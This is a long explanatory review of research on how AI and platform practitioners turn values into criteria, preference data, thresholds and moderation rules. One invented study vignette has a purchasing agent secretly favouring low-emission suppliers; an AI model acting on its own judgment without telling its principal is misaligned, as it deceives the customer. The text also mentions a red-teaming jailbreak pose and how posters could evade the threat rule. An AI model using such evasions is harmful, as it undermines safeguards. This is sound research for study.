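# How practitioners turn human values into rules, datasets and thresholds: what interview and field studies show

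## Who has been studied, and what interviews and fieldwork can show

Companies that build AI systems or run online platforms commonly say that their products respect human values such as safety, fairness and dignity. Software cannot apply a word like "fairness" directly, so somebody has to decide what counts as fair, write it down, and turn it into instructions, labeled examples or numbers. Since about 2019, researchers have studied the people who do this work, mostly by interviewing them and occasionally by watching them.

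*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-person team at a private US university that was building a chatbot in the summer of 2025 to give teaching advice to faculty. One of the researchers spent twelve weeks as a member of the team. The team had to define what makes advice to a teacher good. The developers first drafted scoring criteria from online lists of best practices but found the criteria generic, so they paid teaching consultants to revise them in three 90-minute workshops. The criteria then went into the instructions for a second language model, which scored the chatbot's answers in place of a person (engineers call this "LLM-as-a-judge"). The consultants disagreed with some of the scores, but they had no way to change a criterion and see how the scores changed, so they mostly made small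 edits to the wording. They also found rating whole conversations tedious. The developers took over the rating because they thought they had a fair sense by then of what the experts would say.

The team then had to choose which criteria mattered. The technical lead reasoned that if nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, that criterion was perhaps not important, and the team would try one that distinguished their chatbot from a standard GPT model. This is a sensible way to compare two models but a poor way to define good teaching advice, because the definition leaves out any quality that both models already have.

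### The terms

Human values are what people hold to be good, right or worth protecting. Researchers use the phrase loosely, so it helps to ask which value is at stake. For the chatbot team, the values were teaching quality and privacy. The team gave up on recording real consultations because recording might damage the trust between consultants and faculty.

To operationalize a value is to turn it into something people can apply or measure, such as a rule, a label or a number. The result is often a proxy, a measure used in place of what matters that can diverge from it. A practitioner is anyone whose job is to build, test or govern an AI system or platform. That includes engineers, policy staff and the trust-and-safety teams that write and enforce a company's rules against harmful content and conduct. Discretion is the freedom to choose when the rules do not settle a case, and the technical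 lead had plenty of it. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability in AI products.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A harassment classifier gives each post a score, say between 0 and 1. Engineers build it by fitting it to many posts that people have already marked as harassment or not. Someone then picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts, for example by removing a post or refusing a request. A threshold of 0.9 removes few posts but misses a lot of harassment, while lowering it to 0.5 catches more harassment but also removes more innocent posts. Whoever picks the threshold has to judge which error is worse, because nothing in the classifier settles that.

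The posts are marked by annotators, whom companies pay, often through outside vendors, to label data or compare a model's answers. Annotators follow written guidelines and have to use their own judgment in cases the guidelines don't cover.

Annotators also supply the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator compares two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, though sometimes another model does this. The recorded choices are called preference data. Engineers fit a scoring model to these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The chatbot's training therefore depends on a learned estimate of what annotators prefer, which is another proxy. The mathematics of that step belongs to alignment theory, the research on how to make AI systems act on human intentions or values.

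Developers also write behavior specifications, which set out how a model should behave. Some call theirs a constitution or a model spec. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) lists several ways to use such text in training. A model can learn to reason through the written policy before it answers, or to criticize and revise its own answers against a set of principles. Developers can also subtract reward during RLHF when an answer breaks a rule.

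Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful output. A tester might pose as a novelist who needs a working recipe for a poison, and check whether the model supplies one. Whether supplying the recipe counts as a failure depends on what the company has decided is harmful. Researchers have interviewed red teamers about that decision.

### What the research consists of

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from industry practitioners. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science and other databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new, with a cut-off of August 2025. The field is young, as they found two papers from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

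Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 of the studies. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, and 18 of the workshop studies also used interviews. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher sits with people and asks questions while they work. Most of the evidence about practice therefore comes from what practitioners told researchers.

The sample is also lopsided. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. Fewer than half reported participants' gender and race, and many of those that did noted that they had too many Western, white and male participants. Deng and colleagues left out studies that looked solely at crowdworkers, public-sector developers or academic researchers, so annotators mostly appear in the review alongside the people who hire them, or through those people's accounts. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft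 Research. All nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the material well but have some stake in how this research is seen.

### What people say and what they do

Interviews are good for learning why people acted as they did. Someone watching the chatbot team would have seen that no recordings of real consultations arrived, but it took a conversation with the project manager to learn the reasons. Getting consent for the recordings required extra work, the center saw no direct benefit, and the service itself might have suffered. Interviews are also well suited to learning about constraints such as deadlines and budgets, and about how people understand their own work.

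Practitioners' descriptions of their own work can reveal a lot. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. They kept the word "fairness" out of their invitations so as not to attract only people who already cared about it. Asked for an example of a fairness concern, one participant brought up a COVID-19 dataset and said that if accuracy is above 80%, the model is fair. This rule turns fairness into a threshold, but a model can meet it while failing most of a minority group. If the minority makes up a tenth of the patients, a model that is right about 88% of the other patients and only 10% of the minority is still just over 80% accurate overall.

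The interviewers then explained what they meant by fairness and gave an example, after which the participant's answers became richer and more relevant. Another participant began by saying this was the first time he had heard about fairness, and by the end was describing how to keep sensitive attributes out of a model's decisions. Boufaied and colleagues interpret this as an implicit understanding coming to the surface, but the participants could equally have learned quickly from the interviewer, which is a weakness of the method. For a reader who wants to know what these people do in their everyday work, the first answers are probably the better guide. The researchers could not check later because none of the 26 participants agreed to further contact, so they could only ask "Is this what you meant?" during the interviews.

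Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that the listener will approve of, can also distort interviews. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of AI in museums, warns that participants may have framed their accounts to suit a research team with a background in AI. But the team also recruited through professional contacts, which may have made people more willing to admit to experiments with AI that their employers had not approved. People asked about fairness presumably want to sound conscientious, so their unflattering admissions deserve extra weight. Boufaied and colleagues heard many such admissions. When they asked about techniques for promoting fairness, every answer they coded from the thirteenth participant onward amounted to having no formal technique.

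Observation shows what people do when they are not explaining themselves. In participant observation, the researcher joins in the work. Two doctoral students did this for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), taking regular shifts as junior analysts in a security operations center, where staff investigate possible cyberattacks, so that they did not have to rely only on documents and after-the-fact explanations. Ethnography is the broader term for research in which someone spends an extended period in a setting and takes field notes, usually also drawing on interviews and documents.

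The chatbot study shows what embedded fieldwork adds to interviews. The researcher logged 70.8 hours of observation and could read the team's Slack channels, email threads and successive drafts, so one can follow the training data through every change of plan. After giving up on real consultations, the team staged some with four participants, but found the transcripts too few and too messy. It then had 18 experts type advice to a simulated instructor. This yielded just over 130 dialogues, too few for training, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic ones modeled on them. They lacked the time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and only looked at what the chatbot produced after training. A developer asked in an interview where the data came from could truthfully start with the 18 experts and might never mention the synthetic dialogues.

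Observers can also record what people don't do, which interviews can miss. Between January and April 2024, nine mental-health clinicians met in 19 online workshops to help OpenAI draft rules for how its models should respond to users' mental-health questions. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) report in *PolicyPad* that the clinicians wanted to see how their rules would play out in a model. All of them had internet access during the sessions and could have tried the rules on a public chatbot, but the researchers never saw anyone do it. They suggest that the clinicians were busy with the exercises or did not know how to give a chatbot custom instructions.

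Szymanski and colleagues gained this detail by studying only one team, at one university, for one summer. Their observer, a specialist in evaluating language models, also offered the team her view when it seemed relevant, so she was partly recording work she had taken part in.

Employers can limit what both interviews and fieldwork reveal. Staff at technology companies commonly work under confidentiality agreements, which still bind them when a researcher promises anonymity. A company that gives a researcher access can also ask to read the draft before publication. This is usually to protect trade secrets, but the company could also have an embarrassing passage removed without readers of the final paper knowing. Participants can limit what is reported too. Some of the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed declined to be recorded, and the researchers withheld some quotations at participants'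 request. For the clinicians' workshops, OpenAI and its data partners handled recruitment and payment, and all the collaborators had access to the workshop data, though Feng and colleagues kept their analysis and publications separate from the company's. Such arrangements make it hard to know what a more independent study would have added, though they do not make the findings false.

### From advocates to job titles

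Deng and colleagues describe a clear change over the period they cover. In the earlier studies, individuals mostly took up responsible AI work on their own initiative. Many practitioners had never tested a model for unequal results across groups. Those who had were often reacting to a public incident, or had found a bias "by happenstance", or had started an assessment through "water cooler conversations". Teams improvised ways to explain their models' outputs. Documentation was often missing because few companies gave anyone a reason to write it.

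In studies from 2023 onward, responsible AI work looks more like a profession. Companies employ responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some have standing procedures for fairness tests, and some use good documentation as one measure of an employee's performance. Before 2022, participants often first saw a fairness toolkit (free software for computing fairness measures) when a researcher showed them one. More recent participants report using and adapting these toolkits at work. Some firms have also replaced voluntary guidelines with mandatory checklists and audits.

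Much of the evidence that practitioners have come to take AI ethics more seriously compares different people at different times. A 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues found more practitioners calling fairness important than Holstein and colleagues had found in 2019, but the two teams drew their samples differently. Vaast's evidence is stronger because she interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They described a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously, though this is still their own perception.

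Recruitment may also skew the findings. Once companies have responsible AI staff, researchers can recruit them, and people whose job is fairness testing will naturally describe procedures for it. Boufaied and colleagues did not mention the subject in their invitations, and they heard far less about such procedures. Most of their participants worked in teams of four to 12 people. Both accounts could be accurate if formal practice has grown mainly in large firms with dedicated teams. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues find that startups have more trouble getting organizational support for this work.

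Funding and time for responsible AI work have not grown as fast as the number of job titles. More than 120 of the 161 papers, both early and late, mention that companies often rank responsible AI below other development work. A similar number find that even the people assigned to it lack training. Practitioners worry that this pressure turns their procedures into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues see a precedent in the personnel departments that employers built up in response to anti-discrimination law. The legal scholar Edelman showed that compliance structures there could become detached from real reform. A new job title is good evidence that a company has made someone responsible for a value, but much weaker evidence that the value changed a product.

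### The gap at the frontier

Most of the studies in the review concern predictive or traditional machine learning, which might be used, for example, to score loan applications. Deng and colleagues consider it unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI. They call for research inside the "frontier" laboratories that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where speed and high stakes may produce different habits and lines of accountability. They also want researchers to hear from people they have mostly overlooked, including product managers, lawyers, policy staff and executives. They ask for longer fieldwork too, but concede that access to practitioners is a serious constraint.

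AI safety research has done little to fill the gap. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which almost 94% rely on automated metrics and about 1% study people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a survey and interviews with experts about the barriers to research on people in AI safety and ethics.

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 include people at the laboratories. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four more had done so before. The interviewers offered anonymity, replaced company names with general descriptions, and let participants review their quotes before publication. The study shows that some laboratory staff will talk under these conditions.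 But the interviews were about automating AI research, so they reveal little about how anyone turns fairness or dignity into a rule. The academics in the sample were more skeptical of explosive growth in AI than the laboratory researchers were, which shows why academics make poor stand-ins for laboratory staff.

Feng and colleagues observed workshops close to the point where a frontier company, OpenAI, develops its rules. But the people they observed were outside clinicians, so the workshops cannot show what OpenAI's own staff later did with the draft rules or who decided which to keep.

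Other studies are further removed from model training. The 19 practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) build products on models that other companies have trained. Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community drew on forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). A talk notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) announced work in progress by Ahmed and others on the daily practices of alignment researchers. For *Abstracted Away* (2026), a group of AI researchers studied themselves, recording 16 hours of discussion over six months about their experience of the field. Journalists have also written about the laboratories, as in *What Is Claude?*, The New Yorker's piece on Anthropic, but a magazine feature has no sampling plan or coded field notes that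 others could check. Szymanski and colleagues' observer spent months with a team of three, but no independent researcher in the work described here spent that long among the people who train a frontier model.

Long fieldwork has been easier at the other end of the supply chain, among the platform workers whose labor supports AI systems. For *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), researchers spent a total of eight months between May 2024 and August 2025 studying these workers at seven sites in Bangladesh. They gained access through computer training centers, nonprofit groups, flyers and word of mouth, so they did not need an AI laboratory's permission.

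## Which values practitioners name, and how they reason about them

When asked about their values, practitioners tend to name those they have had reason to think about at work, so it helps to know first where those values come from.

### How a value gets onto a team's list

Many practitioners are given the values they implement. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organizations between April and June 2022. One engineer at a large technology company supposed that conversations about which values to build into a model "happened above my pay grade". By the time the project reached the engineer, somebody had cleared the ethics and there were specific values to implement. A recruitment agency had looked for participants who already applied responsible AI values in their work, so even people interested in the subject may have no say in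 which values they implement.

Law is one common reason practitioners name a value. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, European practitioners often traced their familiarity with privacy and security to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Respondents' knowledge of government initiatives, above all the EU AI Act, best predicted their knowledge of AI ethics principles. The causation could run either way, since people who care about ethics are also more likely to read about the law.

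Even the prospect of a law can have this effect. A product manager at an energy company told Varanasi and Goyal that nobody on the team had thought responsible AI important before there were signs of a future compliance requirement. Colleagues did not want the extra work, and it fell to the manager, who had been reading about the principles out of personal interest.

Company policy probably reaches more people than private reading does. Pant, Hoda and colleagues found in *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2023) that workplace rules were the main reason practitioners knew about AI ethics, and that respondents rated formal education only somewhat helpful as preparation. Employers' own training is uneven. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 software practitioners. Ninety-seven said ethical issues had definitely come up when they joined their employer, and 30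 said such issues definitely had not.

Outside events also lead teams to add values or redefine the ones they have. Some of Varanasi and Goyal's participants used hate speech incidents to raise a value with colleagues. A user researcher in finance described a team that pursued transparency by adding many explanations of the model's output. User feedback then showed that the explanations made people trust the feature too much, and the researcher had to take the problem back to the team.

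Practitioners take up other values because one person insists on them. A program manager called such people "responsible innovation vigilantes" and had started out as one. They could choose values that suited their product, which colleagues working from a company list often could not. But they did this on top of their ordinary jobs, and two participants said that people had given it up because they were juggling both.

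National culture affects which concerns researchers recognize as values. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Di, in which US technology workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. The review treats the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness. But wanting to narrow income gaps is also a concern about fairness, though US companies usually test for a different one.

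### Privacy and the four surveys

Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compare practitioners' priorities and report that privacy came first in all of them. Two are the surveys by Pant and Olson. The others are *AI Ethics*, by Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), and *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, by Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022). The results in the original papers are less clear-cut, partly because only two of the four teams asked what people consider important.

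| Survey | Respondents | What the researchers asked | Where privacy came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 99 practitioners and lawmakers, September 2021 to April 2022 | How significant each principle on a list is | Third (69.7%), behind transparency (77.8%) and accountability (71.7%) |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 175 US practitioners and two comparison groups, published 2022 | Which values matter most, and which should win in a conflict | Ahead of performance and fairness in direct conflicts; the general public picked safety most often overall |
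| Pant and colleagues | 100 practitioners, October 2022 to February 2023 | Which principles they know of | The best-known principle, together with security |
| Olson and colleagues | 217 software practitioners, August 2024 and January 2025 | Which ethical issues their employer's software has | The most common issue (42 of 164 coded responses) |

Privacy is the value practitioners know best and the problem they report most, and they tend to favor it when it competes directly with another value. These findings don't show that practitioners everywhere rank it first.

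Varanasi and Goyal's interviews offer a good explanation of why privacy features so prominently. Eighteen of their 23 participants were comfortable talking about values like privacy and security, which they described as "established". Companies already had compliance departments and dedicated staff for these values, so teams could build on existing work. The user researcher in finance said that teams look at privacy first because everyone knows about it, and only then turn to fairness or explainability, often with just a month or two for the whole job. Three other participants put off values that had no benchmark to measure against. Privacy may therefore come first because it is the easiest to act on, rather than because people care about it most.

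The surveys' results differ more on fairness and transparency, and these results depend heavily on the questions and samples. Lawyers were the largest group of Khan and colleagues' respondents, at 29%, while many of Olson and colleagues' respondents worked on software with no AI in it. "Transparency" also meant different things across the surveys. Khan and colleagues used it to mean explaining a model's logic to stakeholders. Half of the 14 transparency complaints that Olson and colleagues collected were about companies misrepresenting their products, for example with buzzwords, and only one was specifically about algorithms.

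The number of complaints is a poor measure of priority, because few complaints about fairness could mean either that a company handles it well or that nobody there has checked.

### Practitioners compared with the public

Of the four surveys, the one by Jakesch and colleagues comes closest to a real ranking of values, and it is the only one that compares practitioners with the general public. They recruited 743 people to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labeling data) and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed people who failed attention checks, 516, 607 and 140 remained. Of the original 175 practitioners, 156 had answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came from mailing lists inside one large technology company, so they are not a random sample of the profession.

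The survey covered 12 values: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, inclusiveness, dignity, social good, sustainability and solidarity. The researchers took most of them from published AI ethics guidelines and added performance because developers use it to compare models. The survey briefly defined each value. For example, it defined a fair system as one that treats all people equally and works equally well for everyone.

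Participants picked the five values they thought mattered most for AI systems in general. They then rated the importance of seven of the values in particular cases, such as a clinic predicting disease or a streaming service recommending films. Finally, they said which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

In the first task, 76% of the public sample picked safety, and over 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

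Practitioners rated most values, including fairness, as less important than the public did. The researchers' statistical model predicts a fairness rating of 0.81 for a white man from the public sample judging a bank's loan system, and a rating about 0.06 lower for an otherwise similar practitioner. The gap is larger for accountability (0.10), transparency (0.09) and privacy (0.08). These lower ratings are consistent with practitioners putting fairness nearer the top, since someone can score every value lower and still rank fairness higher relative to the others.

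This is why later papers summarize the study differently. Deng and colleagues write that the public cares more than practitioners about transparency, accountability and privacy, which fits the ratings. Others write that practitioners care more than the public about fairness, which is true of the picks but not of the ratings.

The groups mostly agreed on which value should win when two conflicted. Majorities put privacy ahead of both performance and fairness, and safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. Only the choice between fairness and performance really divided people. The public split almost evenly and practitioners leaned more toward fairness, but the difference was small and not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the scenario and for personal background, including politics. Liberal respondents favored fairness, and 52% of the practitioners called themselves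 liberal, compared with 26% of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that politics explains about 27% of the difference in how practitioners evaluated fairness. Some of the apparent influence of the profession may therefore reflect who enters it, or who answers surveys on Twitter.

### Three ways of arguing

A survey of this kind records what people choose but little about why. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, tried to fill that gap by interviewing 11 people who develop, market or sell agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The participants included product managers, software engineers, an applied scientist and a designer. Each 30-minute interview went through three invented stories in ten steps, and at each step the interviewer asked for a decision and the reasons for it.

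In the first story, a sales agent learns to use pushy but legal tactics. In the second, an agent that assigns jobs to field workers starts to favor some of them, and an engineer points out that correcting this would make the schedule less efficient. Customers then begin to use the agent's recommendations in decisions about bonuses and promotions. Next it emerges that the favored workers tend to be men, younger people and people without children. Finally, some of the affected workers go to the press. In the third story, a purchasing agent favors low-emission suppliers without the customer's knowledge.

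Roberts and Zarrin expected people to argue from the 12 values in Jakesch and colleagues' survey. Most rarely did. They talked about the law, company policy and business practice, and the researchers sorted the answers into three "frameworks":

- **Customer-centric** answers treat the AI as a neutral tool and leave responsibility with the customer, within the law. A software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?"
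- **Design-centric** answers look for safeguards in the system, such as feedback, internal checks and a person who makes the final decision.
- **Ethics-centric** answers appeal to right and wrong beyond what law or policy requires. "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," said a product manager.

In the scheduling story, three practitioners who might all choose "fairness" on a survey could respond differently. A customer-centric practitioner could let the employer decide how to use the scores, a design-centric one could require a manager to review each bonus decision, and an ethics-centric one could object to the pattern itself, whatever the employer wanted.

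Roberts and Zarrin report that most participants stuck largely to one framework. They say that sorting the answers by framework rather than by value revealed patterns they might otherwise have missed. They conclude that companies should pay attention to how their staff reason as well as to which values they hold.

The finding that most participants rarely argued from the listed values is fairly credible. The interviewer told them at the start that the stories touched on 12 responsible AI values and that the interview was about how they think about ethics. People who hear that and still answer in terms of contracts and compliance probably do think that way at work. But several questions were about what "your company" should do, which could prompt business answers.

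The evidence for stable frameworks is thinner. One product manager gave ethics-centric answers in eight steps out of ten. If the three labels were random and equally likely, a person would get the same label at least eight times only about once in a hundred. But the steps are not independent, because each story builds on the last answer, and there is no sign that a second person coded the interviews separately. Roberts and Zarrin recommend such a check for future work. The paper uses an engineering manager as its first example of design-centric reasoning but later describes the same manager as someone who "remained Customer-focused", an inconsistency that a second coder might have caught. Roberts and Zarrin also suggest that technical staff lean toward design-centric reasoning, but their leading example of customer-centric reasoning is the engineer with the OneNote question.

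Roberts and Zarrin's study shows that a list of values can miss the considerations people argue from, such as whether something is legal and whose job it is to worry about it. Eleven interviews could not show that frameworks predict decisions better than values do, and Roberts and Zarrin do not claim this. Showing it would require comparing how well each predicts what people decide, and the paper counts the frameworks but not the decisions that went with them. Frameworks and values are also hard to separate, because customer autonomy is part of the definition of the first framework, transparency of the second and fairness of the third.

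### When values collide in one product

Survey researchers tell respondents which values conflict, but on a real project someone has to notice the conflict. A program manager who advises teams at a large technology company described a common sequence to Varanasi and Goyal in which a team finds that its model is unfair, collects more demographic data to correct it, and thereby creates a privacy problem. More often than not, the manager said, teams don't realize they are doing this. When Jakesch and colleagues asked about this conflict in a survey, most respondents favored privacy, but a team can't act on that preference if it thinks it is only fixing fairness.

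People also disagree about what a value means before they weigh it. Someone who oversaw a health prediction model pointed out that some ethnic groups have a higher risk of certain illnesses. An accurate model will flag more people in those groups, which can look like bias to a colleague who expects equal rates. Varanasi and Goyal found that most tensions arose over how to interpret a value, and that teams often abandoned the discussion.

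One conflict in their study involved a technical program manager whose company was building a model to automate street lighting for a client in the energy sector. The team wanted to give priority to areas with more crime, because a blackout is more dangerous there. The client replied that people in those areas also vandalize the lights, so repaired lights would be broken again and the backlog would grow. Both sides used the higher crime as a reason, the team for safety and the client for efficiency.

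In an example with invented numbers, a repaired lamp lasts four weeks in the high-crime district and forty weeks elsewhere. One repair therefore provides 28 lit nights in the high-crime district or 280 elsewhere, and a model that maximizes lit nights per repair will send every crew elsewhere. It will send crews to the high-crime district only if someone gives a lit night there more than ten times the weight of one elsewhere. The principle that safety comes before efficiency doesn't specify that weight, so a team could sincerely hold it, set the weight at three, and still leave the district's lamps unrepaired.

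The real team never set a number. The client had other priorities, the request went into the backlog, and the team stopped pursuing it.

Some practitioners try to raise such disagreements earlier. One user researcher asked colleagues to argue from each other's roles before they settled on a short list, and found that diversity and inclusion caused the most disagreement. Another facilitator added awkward objections to the discussion material, worded as if they came from the team, so that people had to defend their values to each other instead of to an outsider. These methods make a choice explicit, but the study did not examine whether they changed the products.

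### What a ranking can predict

A ranking of values is a reasonable guide to which ones a team will address first. If practitioners know privacy well and their company has staff and procedures for it, they will probably address it before dignity. The ranking also gives some idea of which objections from colleagues they will recognize.

It is much less useful for predicting how a conflict will end, because preferences change with the product. Across all their groups, Jakesch and colleagues found that people put fairness ahead of performance for the bank and the marketing company, and the reverse for the clinic and the streaming service. Knowing who is answering doesn't help much either. The scenario, the group and the respondent's background together explained at most 15% of the variation in people's ratings of a value's importance, and at most 8% of the variation in how they settled conflicts.

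We may learn more from an employer's priorities than from its staff's values. When Olson and colleagues asked what gets the most consideration in decisions about new features, 103 of 180 respondents chose high quality standards, such as performance, safety and accessibility. Respondents who said that satisfying investors came first reported significantly more ethical issues in their employer's software. The same people answered both questions, so a general dislike of an employer could have influenced both answers. Although quality standards were the most common answer, 123 of the 217 respondents reported at least some ethical issues in their employer's software, and 68 of the 181 who answered a further question said that their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

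## How platform policy teams turn values into rules

Policy teams at large online platforms decide what a value like safety will mean for everyone who posts. In 2009, Facebook (now Meta) gave its moderators about one page of guidance. Dave Willner, who joined the moderation team that year, told the legal scholar Kate Klonick that the page listed things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people". The list didn't explain why those things were there, though he didn't think it was wrong. Kettemann and Schulz (2020) quote his account in *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion* as background to their own study of the company. By the time of their fieldwork in 2019, the page had become a detailed rulebook with a formal procedure for changing it.

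### From standards to rules

Charlotte Willner, who also moderated at Facebook in those years, said her training mostly amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down." Lawyers would call this a standard, which states a purpose and leaves the judgment to whoever applies it, as in "don't drive too fast". A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, decides in advance what is allowed. A standard can fit the particular case, but two people may apply it differently. A rule is easier to apply and more predictable, but it prohibits some harmless conduct and allows some harmful conduct.

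Dave Willner set out to replace Facebook's standards with rules. If you tell forty college students to delete all racist speech, he said, they won't agree on what is racist. His first draft ran to about 15,000 words. He called the work a form of technical writing and said you can't tell people to delete photos with ugly clothes in them, but you can tell them to delete photos with orange hats. Anyone can spot an orange hat, but a rule against orange hats doesn't directly address the ugly clothes people objected to.

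Facebook's policy on threats shows how this worked in practice. The standard was roughly that credible threats of violence should come down. A moderator who sees a single post can't easily tell whether its writer is serious, so Jud Hoffman, then the global policy manager, and his team wrote a test that relies on what the post contains. It looks for four details: a time, a place, a method and a target. If a post gives any three of them, the moderator removes it, and the company may alert the authorities. Here is how the test would sort three invented posts:

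| Post | Details given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to shoot Dana Reyes outside the courthouse." | Method, target, place | Removed |
| "Dana Reyes, the reporter, lives at 14 Mill Lane. You know what to do." | Target, place | Stays up |
| "Tonight at Mum's I'm going to strangle my brother for eating my fries." | Time, place, method, target | Removed |

With this test, moderators in Dublin and Hyderabad should reach the same answer, and a supervisor can check whether they did. But the company leaves up the second post, even though it would frighten most reporters, and takes down the third, which wouldn't frighten anyone. People who learn the test can also keep their threats from being removed by including only two details.

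The rules still require some judgment. A manual that leaked in 2012 from oDesk, a contractor that moderated for Facebook, gave a promise to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve as an example of a threat that isn't credible. The promise includes a time, a method and a target, and it escapes removal only because the manual excluded threats that are impossible to carry out. Somebody has to decide what is possible. The manual also treated threats against heads of state as credible whatever details they gave, which was a decision about whom to protect and couldn't have come from counting details.

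Bullying was harder to turn into a rule because the usual definition depends on a difference in social power and a history between two people, and moderators could see neither. Facebook generally settled on a proxy, removing a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and they didn't like it. Hoffman was sure that people exploited this rule, and years later he still didn't know whether it had been the right decision.

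### Why large platforms move toward rules

Facebook's "Feel bad? Take it down" standard worked reasonably well while the company's moderators were mostly recent graduates in California and its users were mostly American college students, because they tended to feel bad about the same things. Then Facebook began to hire moderators abroad. Hoffman recalled that one team in India received a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual, with a "feel bad" standard at the bottom for anything the list had missed. Within a day or two, wrong decisions jumped because the team was removing pictures of open-mouth kissing. The moderators had applied the standard faithfully, but they didn't share the background that had made it work in California.

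The volume of content adds to the pressure. Gillespie (2018) reports in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* that a one-in-a-million event happened 500 times a day on Twitter. A team that discussed each of these for five minutes would be in meetings for more than 40 hours a day. Sixty workers reviewed all of YouTube's flagged videos in 2006, while Vice reported in 2018 that Facebook had roughly 7,500 moderators.

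Smaller platforms can work differently. For *Content or Context Moderation?*, Caplan interviewed representatives of 10 major platforms and described three types of moderation. At "artisanal" companies such as Vimeo and Patreon, employees review cases by hand, and policy is usually written and enforced in the same place. Most of these teams have between five and 200 people, according to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe. "Community-reliant" platforms such as Wikipedia and Reddit set general rules and leave volunteers to make and enforce local ones. "Industrial" companies such as Facebook and Google run global operations with a lot of automation and separate the people who write policy from those who enforce it. The same summary describes their goal as a "decision factory".

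That separation probably pushes a team toward rules as much as volume does. In an artisanal company, the author of a vague policy can explain it to the person at the next desk. *Policy Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes weekly "edge cases" meetings where moderators and policy staff discuss cases the existing rules don't settle. A moderator at an outside vendor on another continent has only the text, so the author has to include everything the moderator needs.

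The three types overlap in practice. TSPA points out that a platform can be both industrial and community-reliant, as Reddit is, with professionals enforcing a few site-wide rules and volunteers adding stricter ones. Industrial companies also keep some artisanal work for cases where a mistake would be serious. Many teams use a simple rule to decide whether a post contains a threat, then a slower, more detailed review to decide whether the threat is credible. A company that worked this way could catch the Mill Lane post, provided the first rule was broad enough to flag it for review.

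Caplan presents the choice as a trade-off between judging content in context and treating it consistently. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held design workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. They agreed that good moderation should be both "consistent" and "contextual", among other qualities. Blackwell attributes companies' failure to achieve these qualities partly to global scale, but also to exploitative labor practices and chronic underinvestment in safety. If she is right, scale is only part of the reason for blunt rules, since companies could pay for more contextual judgment than they do.

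### A complaint's route through Facebook in 2019

Kettemann, an internet law expert, spent a week in late August 2019 with the Product Policy team at Facebook's headquarters in California. He sat in on meetings without taking an active part, joined more of them online in October and November, and interviewed staff between July and December. The project produced 751 numbered notes and tracked 15 concurrent policy changes. His institute paid for the study. Facebook checked the paper for confidential information before publication and asked for no cuts, but its agreement with the researchers prevents anyone else from examining the notes.

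At many companies, a product policy team adapts general rules to one product, such as advertising, according to TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles*. At Facebook, however, that team was responsible for the Community Standards, the public rules for everyone. Kettemann and Schulz don't trace a specific rule change, so suppose a press-freedom group complains about the Mill Lane post while the four-detail test still applies.

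The complaint would first count as a "signal". *Setting Communication Rules for 2.7 Billion People* (2020), the Hans-Bredow-Institut's summary of its own study, reports that changes began with employees' initiative, comments from users or criticism in the media. The team also gathered signals from content reviewers, quality checks and research. Most of these signals had to compete for attention. In late 2019, Facebook was testing a framework that scored each proposal on how severe and common the harm was, whether moderators could cope with a new rule, and how much people disagreed about the subject. A proposal about reporters' addresses would presumably score high on severity.

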